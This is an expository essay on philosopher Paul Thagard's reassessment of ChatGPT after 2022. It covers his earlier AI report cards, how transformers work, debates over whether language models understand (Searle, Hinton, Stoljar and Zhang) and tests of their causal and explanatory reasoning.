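# Paul Thagard on ChatGPT and Large Language Models

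## Thagard's judgment of machines before and after ChatGPT

Paul Thagard (born 1950) is a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, and an emeritus professor at the University of Waterloo. He has built computer models of human thinking for more than forty years, and he writes about the mind for general readers in *Hot Thought*, his Psychology Today blog. In a 2021 book, he rated the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems against human minds and gave them all low marks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, in November 2022, Thagard changed his mind about what machines can do.

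Thagard gave machines low marks in 2021, but he did not think the pursuit of machine intelligence absurd. His judgment is of interest partly because he trained in both philosophy and computer science. His curriculum vitae (Thagard, 2025) lists a doctorate in philosophy from Toronto in 1977, with a thesis on explanation and scientific inference, and a master's degree in computer science from Michigan in 1985. He later directed Waterloo's cognitive science program for nearly twenty years. His best-known idea is explanatory coherence, the theory that people accept the set of hypotheses that best fits together with the evidence and their other beliefs. He has also studied working machines, and in 2008 he and Christopher Parisien published a paper on how Stanley, a driverless Volkswagen, represents the world.

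Thagard's fullest treatment of ChatGPT is *AI Boom or Doom?* (2026), a book manuscript dated 7 January. The acknowledgments say that he reused some material from the blog, but he does not mark which passages. The views on ChatGPT attributed to him below therefore come from the manuscript or his papers, not from particular posts. The book is not yet out, so its final wording may differ. MIT Press now calls it *Boom or Doom?*. Massive Bookshop lists its publication date as 2 February 2027, and Penguin Australia lists it as 16 February.

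### The report cards of 2021

Thagard (2021), in *Bots and Beasts*, compared machines ("bots") and animals ("beasts") with people. He claimed that human intelligence is more than IQ, broke it into features such as decision making, learning and creating, and used these to draw up report cards. According to New Books Network's *Paul Thagard, "Bots and Beasts"*, his checklist had twenty characteristics. The machines he graded included Watson, the IBM computer that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*; AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go; virtual assistants like Alexa; and self-driving cars. The animals included bees, octopuses, dogs, dolphins and chimpanzees.

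Thagard separated the features of intelligence from its mechanisms. A feature is something an intelligent creature can do, such as solve a problem, and a mechanism is the process that enables the creature to do it. In the manuscript, Thagard looks back at the eight benchmarks for mechanisms he had used to rate machines: the use of images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions and language, as well as intentional action and consciousness. He had given every leading system low ratings. Testing mechanisms is a harder test than testing results, because a machine can win a quiz without working anything like a human contestant.

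Animals also fell far short of people, but Thagard ranked many of them above machines on consciousness. In *Policy Recommendations*, a text drawn from the book's last chapter, he argued that experiments give good reasons to credit many kinds of animals with consciousness, including degrees of pain and emotion. He placed the beginnings of consciousness at about the level of fish, which put fish ahead of Watson on this benchmark. He concluded that conscious animals have moral standing, meaning that their interests count when people decide how to treat them. Computers were so limited in cognition, emotion and consciousness that the question of their moral standing could wait.

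In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard concluded that filling in the gaps in AI performance would probably take centuries rather than decades. Thagard (2025), in *Notes for Chapter 1*, traces the statement to page 90, the last page of the chapter on machines. In the policy chapter, he likewise saw no immediate prospect of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. He expected that fifty years later people would have new technologies for "augmenting but not replacing human intelligence".

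Thagard made this forecast when GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in 2020, was already public. GPT-3 was a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can answer questions and write. *Live Web Links*, the book's list of online references, includes in its links for the machines chapter a July 2020 discussion of GPT-3 by philosophers on the website Daily Nous. Thagard therefore knew of the technology that later overturned his forecast, but the discussion had not led him to shorten his estimate.

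In 2022 Thagard published "Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism" in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its links to inputs, outputs and other states, not by what it is made of. It leads to substrate independence, the idea that the same mind could run on neurons, silicon or anything else that supports the same pattern of activity. Thagard objects that thinking takes energy, and that the energy it takes depends on the material that does the thinking.

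The paper's energy argument is separate from the forecast, and ChatGPT challenged only the forecast. A machine that writes as well as a person refutes a prediction that machines will not soon write well, but its writing does not show that it has the same kind of mind as the person. Thagard uses the energy argument to dispute that inference. He still considers the physical side in the manuscript, where he treats ChatGPT as a system that includes its special hardware and promises a solution to the mind-body problem inspired by how current AI combines hardware and software.

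### "Never been so wrong so fast"

*Bots and Beasts* went on sale on 19 October 2021, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book. ChatGPT appeared thirteen months later, in a version Thagard calls ChatGPT 3.5. Thagard writes that it astonished him because it answered difficult questions in good prose, often with insight, "although occasionally just wrong". ChatGPT 4 followed within a few months and was much better. Thagard writes that he has "never been so wrong so fast" as in his prediction of centuries.

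He adds that the first ChatGPT was the first program he had seen convincingly pass the Turing test, the game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which people have to guess whether they are dealing with a person or a computer. He also draws up a list of feats that no single human being could match in full. The new models can

- pass the examinations that qualify doctors and lawyers in the United States;
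- write working code in dozens of programming languages, and turn English into any of about a hundred other languages and back;
- work out mathematical problems of many kinds, deal with scientific questions whatever the field, and tutor learners;
- compose poems in any standard style, write short stories and generate images;
- construct philosophical arguments.

From this he concludes that "a new class of intelligent beings has entered the universe".

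The list mainly shows the models' breadth. Plenty of people can do any one of these things, and many can do it better than the models he was describing, but no one can do them all. Thagard also rates ChatGPT's poems and stories as better than most people could write, and its scientific reasoning as better than that of people without an advanced degree. He bases his estimate on his own experiments and on extensive tests by others.

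### How the models work

The manuscript's short technical account partly explains why the forecast failed. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". Thagard prefers the term "generative AI" to "large language model" because these systems also handle images and sounds, and because their output was not in their training data.

When someone types "Do cats chase chipmunks?", the program breaks the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A list of vectors does not by itself record word order, which is needed to distinguish a cat chasing a chipmunk from a chipmunk chasing a cat. So the program adds numbers to each vector that mark the token's place in the sequence, computing them with sine and cosine functions.

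The next step is attention, which Google researchers made central in their 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need". For each token, the program computes scores that determine how much every other token should contribute to its interpretation, so "chase" can take on a meaning that suits cats rather than, say, an engraver of silver. Thagard warns that the word "attention" is misleading, because human attention narrows consciousness to a few items while the machine's version covers hundreds or thousands at once. The vectors also pass through a large network of artificial neurons, and the program then predicts the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

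The network's skill depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that Thagard compares to the connections between brain cells. During training, the program makes predictions about existing text, and a procedure called backpropagation uses the errors to adjust the parameters slightly and improve the predictions. GPT-3 had billions of parameters, and Thagard puts GPT-4 at more than a trillion. Further training on human feedback then makes the model less likely to produce content such as bomb-making instructions and racist stereotypes. Models from 2024 onward added chain-of-thought reasoning, which works through a problem in written steps before giving an answer. They may also produce several such chains and choose the most common answer. This moves much of the computing from training to answering.

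Thagard lists the ability to handle any topic among the reasons large language models outperformed earlier AI programs. Those programs worked in one domain, as did most of the systems he had graded, such as AlphaZero, which played board games, and self-driving cars. Anyone who looked at those systems in 2021 could reasonably suppose that each missing ability would need its own research program and that the work might take centuries. Instead, a single training method, given more text and computing power, improved many abilities at once. Thagard does not explain his mistake this way, but his list of what made the new models powerful fits this explanation well.

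### Which gaps closed

Language is the clearest success among the eight benchmarks, and nobody who accepts Thagard's list of feats could still give the machines a low mark for it. The machines have also improved a good deal on images, since they accept pictures as input and produce new ones. But producing a picture is not obviously the same as thinking in pictures, as a person does when working out whether a sofa will fit through a door. Concepts, rules and analogies are harder to grade from outside, because a correct answer does not reveal the process behind it. Those grades depend largely on Thagard's tests of the models' reasoning and on his view of what understanding is.

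When Thagard wrote, ChatGPT only half met the criterion of intentional action. He observed that on its own it can explain how to milk a cow but cannot milk one. He saw this gap closing through robots that run on such models and through "agentic" AI, the name that spread in 2025 for models that act on the world as well as describe it.

Thagard's view on the two remaining benchmarks, emotion and consciousness, has hardly changed since 2021. In the manuscript, he asks what it would take for a model to become conscious. He also raises the possibility that, in the remote future, a model with consciousness, emotions and moral reasoning might claim the rights of a person.

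This makes his confession of error a little more sweeping than it needed to be. He forecast that *filling in the gaps* would take centuries, and by his own later account some of the gaps are still there. If consciousness in machines takes another two hundred years, his sentence on page 90 will have been right about that part. ChatGPT made his marks for language and his sense of the general pace obsolete. Those were the parts that mattered in practice, because a machine does not need feelings to replace a customer service agent or write propaganda.

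### Neither doomer nor boomer

Thagard's higher estimate of AI's ability changed his view of its danger. In 2021 he reasoned that people could calm their fears of a robot apocalypse because there was no immediate prospect of artificial general intelligence. Having given up that premise, he now writes that AI "is becoming capable of causing great harm to human beings", and that he would be greatly relieved if its accomplishments turned out to be mere hype from technology companies.

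Thagard still does not predict human extinction. He rejects both the label "doomer", for people who think AI is certain to wipe out humanity, and "boomer", for those who expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms. He expects gains in fields such as medicine and education. The worst outcomes he lists include environmental damage from the models' energy use and a nuclear war started by miscalculations by AI models in rival countries. He considers both more plausible than a takeover so complete that people survive only as slaves. He holds that people and their governments can still choose the outcome, and he argues that regulation is urgent.

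Thagard held many of these views before ChatGPT. In 2021 he wanted an international ban on killer robots and close monitoring of biased automated decisions, and he summed up his policy as "need not greed". The needs he meant were autonomy, competence and relatedness (ties to other people), and he sorts the harms of the new AI by the same three needs. He argues that weapons and disinformation threaten autonomy, job losses threaten competence, and artificial girlfriends threaten relatedness.

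On emotion, however, Thagard's earlier advice is hard to reconcile with his later worry. In 2021 he suggested that designers might keep AI from usurping humans by limiting its causal understanding, creativity and emotions. In 2026 he objected to technology magnates who would hand the world to superintelligent machines "incapable of caring about people". A machine without emotions would be incapable of caring in this sense, so limiting AI's emotions would help to produce the kind of machine he now fears.

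## Whether ChatGPT understands what it says

Thagard says that ChatGPT and similar models already understand a lot, and that closer contact with the world will deepen their understanding. He is replying to an imaginary opponent who calls him gullible, says that ChatGPT's fluency has fooled him, and objects that a machine could write sonnets and pass the bar exam without understanding what it says.

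Thagard treats understanding as a matter of degree. He distrusts the "I've got it" feeling that people often equate with understanding, because they also get it from listening to politicians who teach them nothing about economics. He thinks understanding something means connecting it coherently with what one already knows, applying that knowledge in new situations, generalizing about it, thinking deeply about it and communicating it to others. He holds that ChatGPT can already do all of these, based mainly on conversations in which he tested its reasoning about causes and counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different).

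A skeptic will not accept the whole list as a neutral test, because "what one already knows" and "think deeply" presuppose that ChatGPT can know and think, which the skeptic denies. Applying, generalizing and communicating are easier to check from outside, and most of the argument depends on them.

ChatGPT's own statements are weak evidence of whether it understands what it says. When Thagard raised the question, it answered that its understanding was fundamentally different from a human being's, because it had only its training data and no personal experiences or emotions. He suggests, reasonably, that this modesty may come from human trainers who were told not to let it scare users. He also reports that early versions denied knowing things as people do, while ChatGPT 5 claims extensive knowledge. Training can produce such claims as well as denials.

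### Does good prediction require understanding?

Thagard finds better support in an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Critics call large language models glorified autocomplete because they are trained to predict the next word. Hinton accepts the description but argues that a system can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding what people are saying, so training it to predict that well means "forcing it to understand".

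A program might have to complete the sentence "She left the ice cream on the dashboard all afternoon, and when she came back it had". It will do badly if it knows only which words tend to follow "it had", but well if it somehow takes account of heat and ice cream. There are also far too many possible sentences for any network to store them all with their endings.

The weak step in Hinton's argument is "no other way". *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements. EQUATION uses Newton's physics to compute the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On a test that suits the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Yet EQUATION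 seems to have the better grasp of falling objects, and unlike LOOK-UP, it can predict the distance for a time that is not in the table. Success on new cases is therefore much better evidence for Hinton's view than a high test score.

Training a network to predict can evidently produce either a sound model of a subject or a patchwork that works nearly as well except in unusual cases. Chen and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained on legal sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model had seen only lists of moves, but the researchers could recover the positions on the board from its internal states. Another model, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. Hinton gives a good reason to expect some understanding in a strong predictor, but how much it understands, and what, has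 to be checked case by case.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle, an American philosopher, raised an objection that applies no matter how well a program predicts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he follows rules, written in English, for choosing which symbols to hand back based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. Without his knowledge, the people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers". In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English.

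The rules are a program, and Searle is the computer that runs it. If running the right program were enough for understanding, he would understand Chinese. He does not, so it is not enough. Better rules would not help, because he could also follow them without understanding Chinese. In a 1999 restatement, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he added that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". In his terms, computers have syntax (rules for handling symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

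Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He also accepted that understanding comes in degrees, since he understood English well, French less and German less still. But he held that a computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his German, so Thagard's appeal to degrees does not answer him. Some critics object that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that if the man memorized the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

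### Thagard's replies

Thagard objects that the new models are far more than lookup tables. Their networks are vast, and attention relates many symbols to one another, which produces a rich "word-to-word meaning".

The size of the network does not affect Searle's argument. He meant it to cover any formal program, even one that copied every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he imagined a man running such a program by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes. A transformer's calculations are also arithmetic, so a person could in principle work through them with a pencil, given far more than a lifetime, without learning any Chinese.

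Thagard could make a better case here with a point he makes elsewhere, in defense of the idea that ChatGPT has representations (structures or processes that stand for things). He says that a single parameter represents nothing, just as a single synapse represents nothing, but a trained network can represent things in the world. If so, it may be a mistake to look for understanding in the man with the pencil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole in which a person's neurons are conscious and think only in Chinese, but together produce someone who understands only English. We therefore can't infer that a whole doesn't understand something from the fact that its parts don't. Searle's example of the man who memorizes is meant to answer this argument, but it succeeds only if a person must understand everything that any process inside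 him understands, and Searle gives little argument for that.

Word-to-word meaning is a weaker defense. Someone who learns that glims eat trobs, and that trobs are smaller than glims, knows how the words relate but not what either animal is. That person at least knows what eating is, while a system with only relations among words would not know even that. Thagard does not rely on word-to-word meaning alone, and names connection to the world as the other main source of meaning.

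Thagard says that today's models have that connection second-hand, through training texts written by people who had observed the world and acted on it. Much human knowledge is also second-hand. Thagard has never been to India, for example, but he has a pretty good understanding of the Taj Mahal from reading about it.

The comparison is only partly fair, since Thagard had seen domes and marble before he read about the Taj Mahal, and a model trained only on text has seen nothing. But some philosophers hold that second-hand contact is enough for a word to refer. Chen and colleagues report their argument that a model can refer to Napoleon because its training connects it to him through human writers, much as history connects living speakers to him. Critics think reference requires more, such as senses and movement, or an intention to communicate. Even if second-hand contact is enough for reference,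 the Chinese Room already has it, because people who knew about restaurants and hamburgers wrote the stories that Searle receives. Such contact can explain how the symbols come to be about hamburgers, but not how whoever handles them comes to understand that they are.

Thagard adds that ChatGPT accepts images, so its representations can rest partly on pictures. But a picture enters the model as a vector, just as a word does, and Searle had already argued that input from a television camera would only give the man in the Chinese room more symbols. Thagard could answer that the brain also turns both sights and words into the firing of neurons. Searle would reply that neurons have causal powers that might be missing if their pattern of firing were copied in another material. He never identified those powers, so this part of his argument is incomplete.

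Thagard relies most on the reply that appeals to robots. He expects them to add touch, hearing and smell, and says that this will put "the last nail in the coffin" of Searle's thought experiment. Searle had already considered robots in 1980. He imagined the man inside a robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its arms and legs. The man does not know this and keeps matching shapes. Searle also remarked that anyone who appeals to robots "tacitly concedes" that cognition is more than symbol manipulation, because the appeal adds causal relations with the outside world.

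Thagard concedes Searle's point that a program by itself does not make a mind. This fits his own views, since he counts the hardware as part of ChatGPT and argued in 2022 against the idea that the same mind could run on any material. But he thinks a model without a robot body understands a good deal, while Searle thinks it understands nothing. Future robots cannot settle that disagreement, so Thagard's case for today's models has to rest on what they have already gained from human texts and images. He cites driverless cars as proof that machines can use sensors to learn to operate in the world, but this does not answer Searle, who was willing to imagine a robot that behaved exactly like a person.

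### Understanding without feeling

Thagard grants that current models lack emotions, consciousness, and the know-how that comes from having a body. His example is the difference between pushing and pulling. ChatGPT explains it well and gives examples from many fields, but it has never pushed on a stuck door. A model connected to a robot could learn what pushes and pulls do to objects, but he says it would still have no conscious experience of doing either.

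Thagard thinks ChatGPT's lack of a body limits its understanding, but its lack of feeling does not. He points out that the feeling of "I've got it" is unreliable and that much human knowledge works without awareness, such as knowing how to skate or form a grammatical sentence. Even a plain fact, such as that cows give milk, can guide a person's inferences without coming to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that Searle's original argument does not directly support his later shift from understanding to consciousness. Someone who rejects the link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates the first without the second.

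These examples show that a conscious being can know things without attending to them. They don't show whether a being that is never conscious can understand anything, and the answer may depend on the subject. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't felt love, not that she misuses the word. Thagard's position is convincing for gravity or vaccines, but much less so for love or grief, where having felt the emotion seems to be part of understanding it.

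### Is ChatGPT a thinker at all?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) reach a conclusion like Searle's with a different argument. They argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. But they hold that thinkers are by nature rational, and so conclude that ChatGPT does not think.

The first premise concerns ChatGPT's inferences, not whether its answers are wrong. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, explain that Stoljar and Zhang call a subject rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. Suppose ChatGPT answers that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. On Stoljar and Zhang's view, any beliefs behind the answer concern patterns among words, roughly that "Ottawa" tends to follow "the capital of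 Canada is". Drawing a conclusion about a city from this would confuse a word with the thing it names. If the conclusion is also about words, the inference may be correct, but ChatGPT is then reasoning only about words.

Thagard would deny that the model's internal states are only about words, since he holds that they represent things such as cities and cats. Even if they were only about words, patterns in text can be good evidence about the world. Most people who write about Canada, for example, know its capital, and a reasoner who took this into account could infer the capital from the pattern without confusion.

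Gottlieb and colleagues attack the other premise. Stoljar and Zhang say that if a supposed thinker never responds correctly to its evidence, it is better to conclude that it is not a thinker. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that a bad inference, such as one in a faulty proof, is still an inference, and that to infer is to think, so an irrational ChatGPT would still be a thinker.

Gottlieb and colleagues offer Thagard little support, however. They suspect that if large language models think at all, they only associate, moving from one idea to another as a person moves from "Paris" to "France". They distinguish inference from association by whether reasons can change it. Only new conditioning can change an association, so someone who vomited after eating a certain fish will feel sick at its smell even after learning that poison was to blame. Further training changes a model in much the same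 way, through repeated exposure or through reward and penalty. A model will often drop a claim when a user gives it a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues reply that conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and that a model cannot acquire a belief unless its parameters change.

This is the least convincing part of their case. A person with severe amnesia can follow an argument and withdraw a claim, even if they remember none of it the next day. Gottlieb and colleagues also admit that it does not look much like associative learning when a model infers a rule from examples in a prompt, such as 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7, and correctly continues with 4 → 9. If that is real reasoning, even temporarily, it meets Thagard's requirement that knowledge carry over to new situations.

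### What would count as evidence

Chen and colleagues set out how to assess a claim that a system understands something, without choosing between these views. The assessor names the system and the subject, then says what understanding consists in, which may be the system's internal workings, what it can do, or both. Some philosophers also require the right causal history or the right experiences. The assessor then checks whether the evidence fits the chosen account and is broad enough for the claim.

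Thagard's statement that models "already understand a lot" is too loose for this procedure because it covers topics as different as gravity and grief. His criteria are mostly about ability, although in 2021 he also graded machines on their mechanisms. His conversations with ChatGPT are direct evidence if understanding is an ability, as long as the questions go beyond its training material. If understanding depends on internal workings, the conversations are indirect evidence, and researchers also need probes like those in the Othello study. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, partly because graduates who score well usually also have experience and general ability, which a model with the same score may lack.

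More probing could narrow Thagard's dispute with Stoljar and Zhang, because it bears on whether a model's states track cities or only the names of cities. Experiments on how models respond to reasons could also narrow his dispute with Gottlieb and colleagues. Thagard's tests can refute a critic who predicts that ChatGPT will fail at some task, but they can't refute Searle, who granted from the start that the machine could answer perfectly.

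## Whether ChatGPT can reason, explain and create

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that models like ChatGPT cannot explain anything, and the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that they cannot innovate as small children do when they work out causes. Thagard tested both claims on ChatGPT. He also tested its explanatory inference, or abduction, which means forming hypotheses that would explain the evidence and judging which explains it best.

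People make such inferences all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone learns that Tim and Harry, who had fallen out, went jogging together, and infers that they are friends again. This is sensible but could be wrong, because the two may be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, divides the task into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. It notes that Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who gave abduction its logical form, described it sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. A program may be good at choosing hypotheses but poor at inventing them, so it matters which ability a test measures.

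### How explanatory coherence selects a hypothesis

Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is mainly about selecting among hypotheses. A hypothesis fits together with the evidence it explains and with other hypotheses that help to explain the same thing. It conflicts with statements that contradict it or compete with it. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1998) turned this idea into a mathematical problem. Two statements that fit together have a positive constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting both or rejecting both. Two statements that conflict have a negative constraint, which a person satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight. The most coherent view is the division into accepted and rejected statements for which the satisfied constraints have the highest total weight, *W*.

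One of Thagard's questions to ChatGPT, about the cause of global warming, gives a small example, here with invented weights. The two observations are that temperatures have risen and that carbon dioxide has built up in the atmosphere. The two hypotheses are that human energy use is warming the planet and that the warming is a random fluctuation. Human energy use explains both observations, so it has a positive constraint of weight 2 with each. Random fluctuation explains only the temperatures, so it has one positive constraint of weight 2. The hypotheses compete, so there is a negative constraint of weight 3 between them. In Thagard's theory, observations also have some acceptability of their own, so accepting each one adds 3.

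| Hypothesis accepted | Observations accepted | From observations | From explanations | From competition | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | Both | 6 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Random fluctuation | Both | 6 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both hypotheses | Both | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Random fluctuation | Temperatures only | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

Human energy use wins with 13, and none of the other twelve possible divisions scores higher. On the temperature evidence alone, the two hypotheses would tie at 8, so the carbon dioxide evidence breaks the tie. The bottom row describes a person who still believes in random fluctuation and denies that carbon dioxide has built up. That view is consistent, but it requires rejecting too much evidence.

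The answer depends on the weights. If the competition between the hypotheses had a weight of only 1, accepting both would win by 12 to 11, which isn't absurd, since human activity and chance could both affect temperatures. The number of possible divisions also grows quickly, from 16 for four statements to more than a billion for thirty, so Thagard's program ECHO uses a small neural network to look for a good division without trying them all.

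In *Changing Minds About Climate Change*, Thagard and Findlay ran a computer simulation in which the evidence led to acceptance of important conclusions about global warming. They used a second model, of emotional coherence, to explain why some people resist those conclusions for political or economic reasons. The example roughly illustrates how this can happen. If a person's dislike of regulation adds 3 to every view that rejects human energy use as the cause, random fluctuation wins by 14 to 13, even though the evidence is the same.

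### Does ChatGPT choose theories this way?

In *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?*, Thagard (2024) proposed benchmarks for explanatory inference and applied them to ChatGPT. He concluded that it both creates and evaluates hypotheses in many domains, although it is limited to words and pictures. In the book manuscript, which includes a chapter based on the paper, Thagard says ChatGPT is excellent at comparing rival theories in more than twenty domains and picking the best one. For instance, it preferred a theory based on human energy use to one based on random fluctuation.

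Thagard also asked ChatGPT how it did this. It replied that it used neither explanatory coherence nor Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in. Thagard was astonished when it then gave an acute comparison of both methods with its own. He suspects that training gives the network something like the constraints of explanatory coherence, so that the many documents contradicting a false claim outweigh a stray one that makes it. He presents this as a project for future research, and admits that ChatGPT's method is more opaque than ECHO's, where anyone can inspect the statements, links and weights.

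Global warming is a poor test of whether ChatGPT weighs evidence or only repeats the majority opinion. A huge number of documents name human energy use as the cause, so it would give the same answer either way. Thagard proposes to judge ChatGPT by the detailed reasons it gives for preferring a theory. Those reasons can help us decide whether to believe the conclusion, because an argument can be sound whoever produced it, but they appear in the same documents, so ChatGPT could be repeating them too. A better test would use invented theories and evidence, then change one observation and check whether the verdict changes when it should.

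### The apple

Chomsky made his case in "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a March 2023 New York Times essay written with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. They granted that machine learning can describe and predict, for example by reporting that an apple fell or forecasting that it will fall if someone lets go. But they held that an explanation also needs causes and counterfactuals, such as "The apple would not have fallen but for the force of gravity." They claimed that machine learning "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".

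Thagard tried their own example on ChatGPT 4. He asked what happens when someone holding an apple opens their hand, and it answered in about a hundred words that the apple falls because of gravity, in accord with Newton's laws. When he asked what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, ChatGPT answered that the apple would still be in the hand, which would be pushing up as hard as gravity pulled down. He then asked about opening the hand in a world without gravity, and it said the apple would not fall because nothing would pull it down. ChatGPT 3.5 gave similar but shorter answers, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a more detailed answer. Google's Gemini and Thagard's son Adam, an engineer, both did about as well as ChatGPT.

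If Chomsky and his colleagues meant that such a program could not produce explanations of this kind, three short questions were enough to show that they were wrong. Thagard is right that they seem to have argued from a general idea of machine learning without looking closely at what ChatGPT does. They could still claim that the answers are not real explanations, but the apple example would not support that claim, since the program's answers are the same as the engineer's.

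The test is weaker evidence of how far the ability extends. Falling apples are among the most familiar examples in physics, and many textbooks discuss what would happen without gravity. Thagard also recommends asking what would have happened if the United States had not dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945. That question is harder, but historians have debated it at length and nobody can check the answer. His question to Grok 3 about how many elephants fit in an Olympic swimming pool is a better test, because the problem is unusual and anyone can check the arithmetic. He was responding to Gary Marcus, a critic who says that generative AI cannot capture the common sense that toddlers have about things like containers. Thagard found Grok's answer, which included a joke about Marcus, mathematically and physically sound.

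### The gooble

Gopnik bases her objection on an experiment. In 2000, she and David Sobel showed children a machine set off by certain objects, called "blickets". The children worked out which objects were blickets from their effect on the machine, not from their color or shape. When Gopnik and her colleagues gave this kind of task to LaMDA, an earlier Google language model, it failed. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models are excellent imitators but cannot innovate as small children do.

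Thagard gave ChatGPT a version of the 2000 experiment with "blicket" changed to "gooble", so that it could not look up the published answer. It instantly inferred that setting off the machine was what mattered, and correctly identified the gooble. Gemini, which replaced LaMDA, also behaved like the children. Thagard concluded that Gopnik's team had tested a now-obsolete model, and he predicted that ChatGPT 4, Gemini, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could handle many of her other causal tasks.

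His result shows that not all language models fail as LaMDA did, but it is less clear whether ChatGPT worked the puzzle out, because a new name hides only the most obvious clue. A model trained on articles about blickets can still recognize a story in which objects of different colors and shapes set off a machine and someone asks which of them has a strange name. The written version is also easier in one respect, because the description has already picked out the events that matter, which a child would have to notice.

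Thagard also relied on ChatGPT's later account of its reasoning. It described forming hypotheses about what might set off the machine, and said it had not used Bayesian probabilities because the relevant ones were not available. He suspects that the same is true of children. He thought the analysis too subtle to have come from human feedback during training, and took it as a sign that the model was not merely imitating. But psychologists have published a good deal on how children solve this puzzle, including work by Gopnik that uses Bayesian networks, so ChatGPT could have learned from them how to describe the reasoning. Thagard is also inconsistent. When ChatGPT denied understanding things as people do, he suggested that trainers had taught it to be modest. Its account of how it found the gooble deserves the same suspicion, so its correct answer is better evidence of reasoning than the account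 is.

### What controlled tests found

Other researchers' tests gave less favorable results. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) covered four OpenAI models, up to GPT-4, and concluded that ChatGPT was good at explaining why one event led to another but was not a good causal reasoner, because it was unreliable at deciding whether a causal link existed. Its performance changed with the words used for "cause", and fell as a sentence mentioned more events or placed them further apart. *A criterion for Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) tested GPT-4 on abstract causal problems without familiar settings and found its abilities limited as soon as the problems became slightly complicated.

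These findings are compatible with Thagard's. He mostly asked for explanations, which was ChatGPT's strength, and his puzzles were short. He posed each question informally and judged the answers himself, so his tests could show that ChatGPT was able to do something, but not how often it would succeed or whether different wording would have made it fail.

Models have become much better since then, at least at choosing explanations. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test in which a program reads two observations and picks the more likely explanation. For example, if Jenny left a window open and came home to a mess, a burglar is a likely explanation. The best model in 2019 got 68.9% right, compared with 91.4% for people. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a sample of 50 of these questions.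 GPT-5.6-Luna scored 88.0% when it answered directly and 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The sample is too small to show that the model beats people, but the large gap seen in 2019 has gone.

Inventing an explanation is harder than choosing one. One of the models, Qwen-3.5-27B, chose correctly 92.0% of the time after writing out its reasoning. When it had to write its own explanations for the same material, another model acting as judge accepted only 52.7% of them. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since guessing between two options already gives 50%, and the judge may reject a good explanation that differs from the reference answer. Still, a model can score high at choosing without scoring as high at inventing. Jev, a decision system that is not a language model, scored 86.7% at choosing, so a system can do well at that task without anything like a conversation about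 causes.

AbductionBench covers 27 sets of problems in ten domains, some of which supply the evidence gradually. In one, a model has to name the group behind a cyberattack and may change its answer as more evidence arrives over four to six turns. The models rarely revised their first hypothesis. This matters for Thagard's suspicion about coherence, because a program like ECHO reconsiders everything when a new observation comes in, as it did when the carbon dioxide broke the tie in the example above. The result is not decisive, because a correct first answer needs no revision. The researchers also turned off or minimized the models' built-in reasoning for this task, and the eight models tested did not include the most powerful ones of late 2026.

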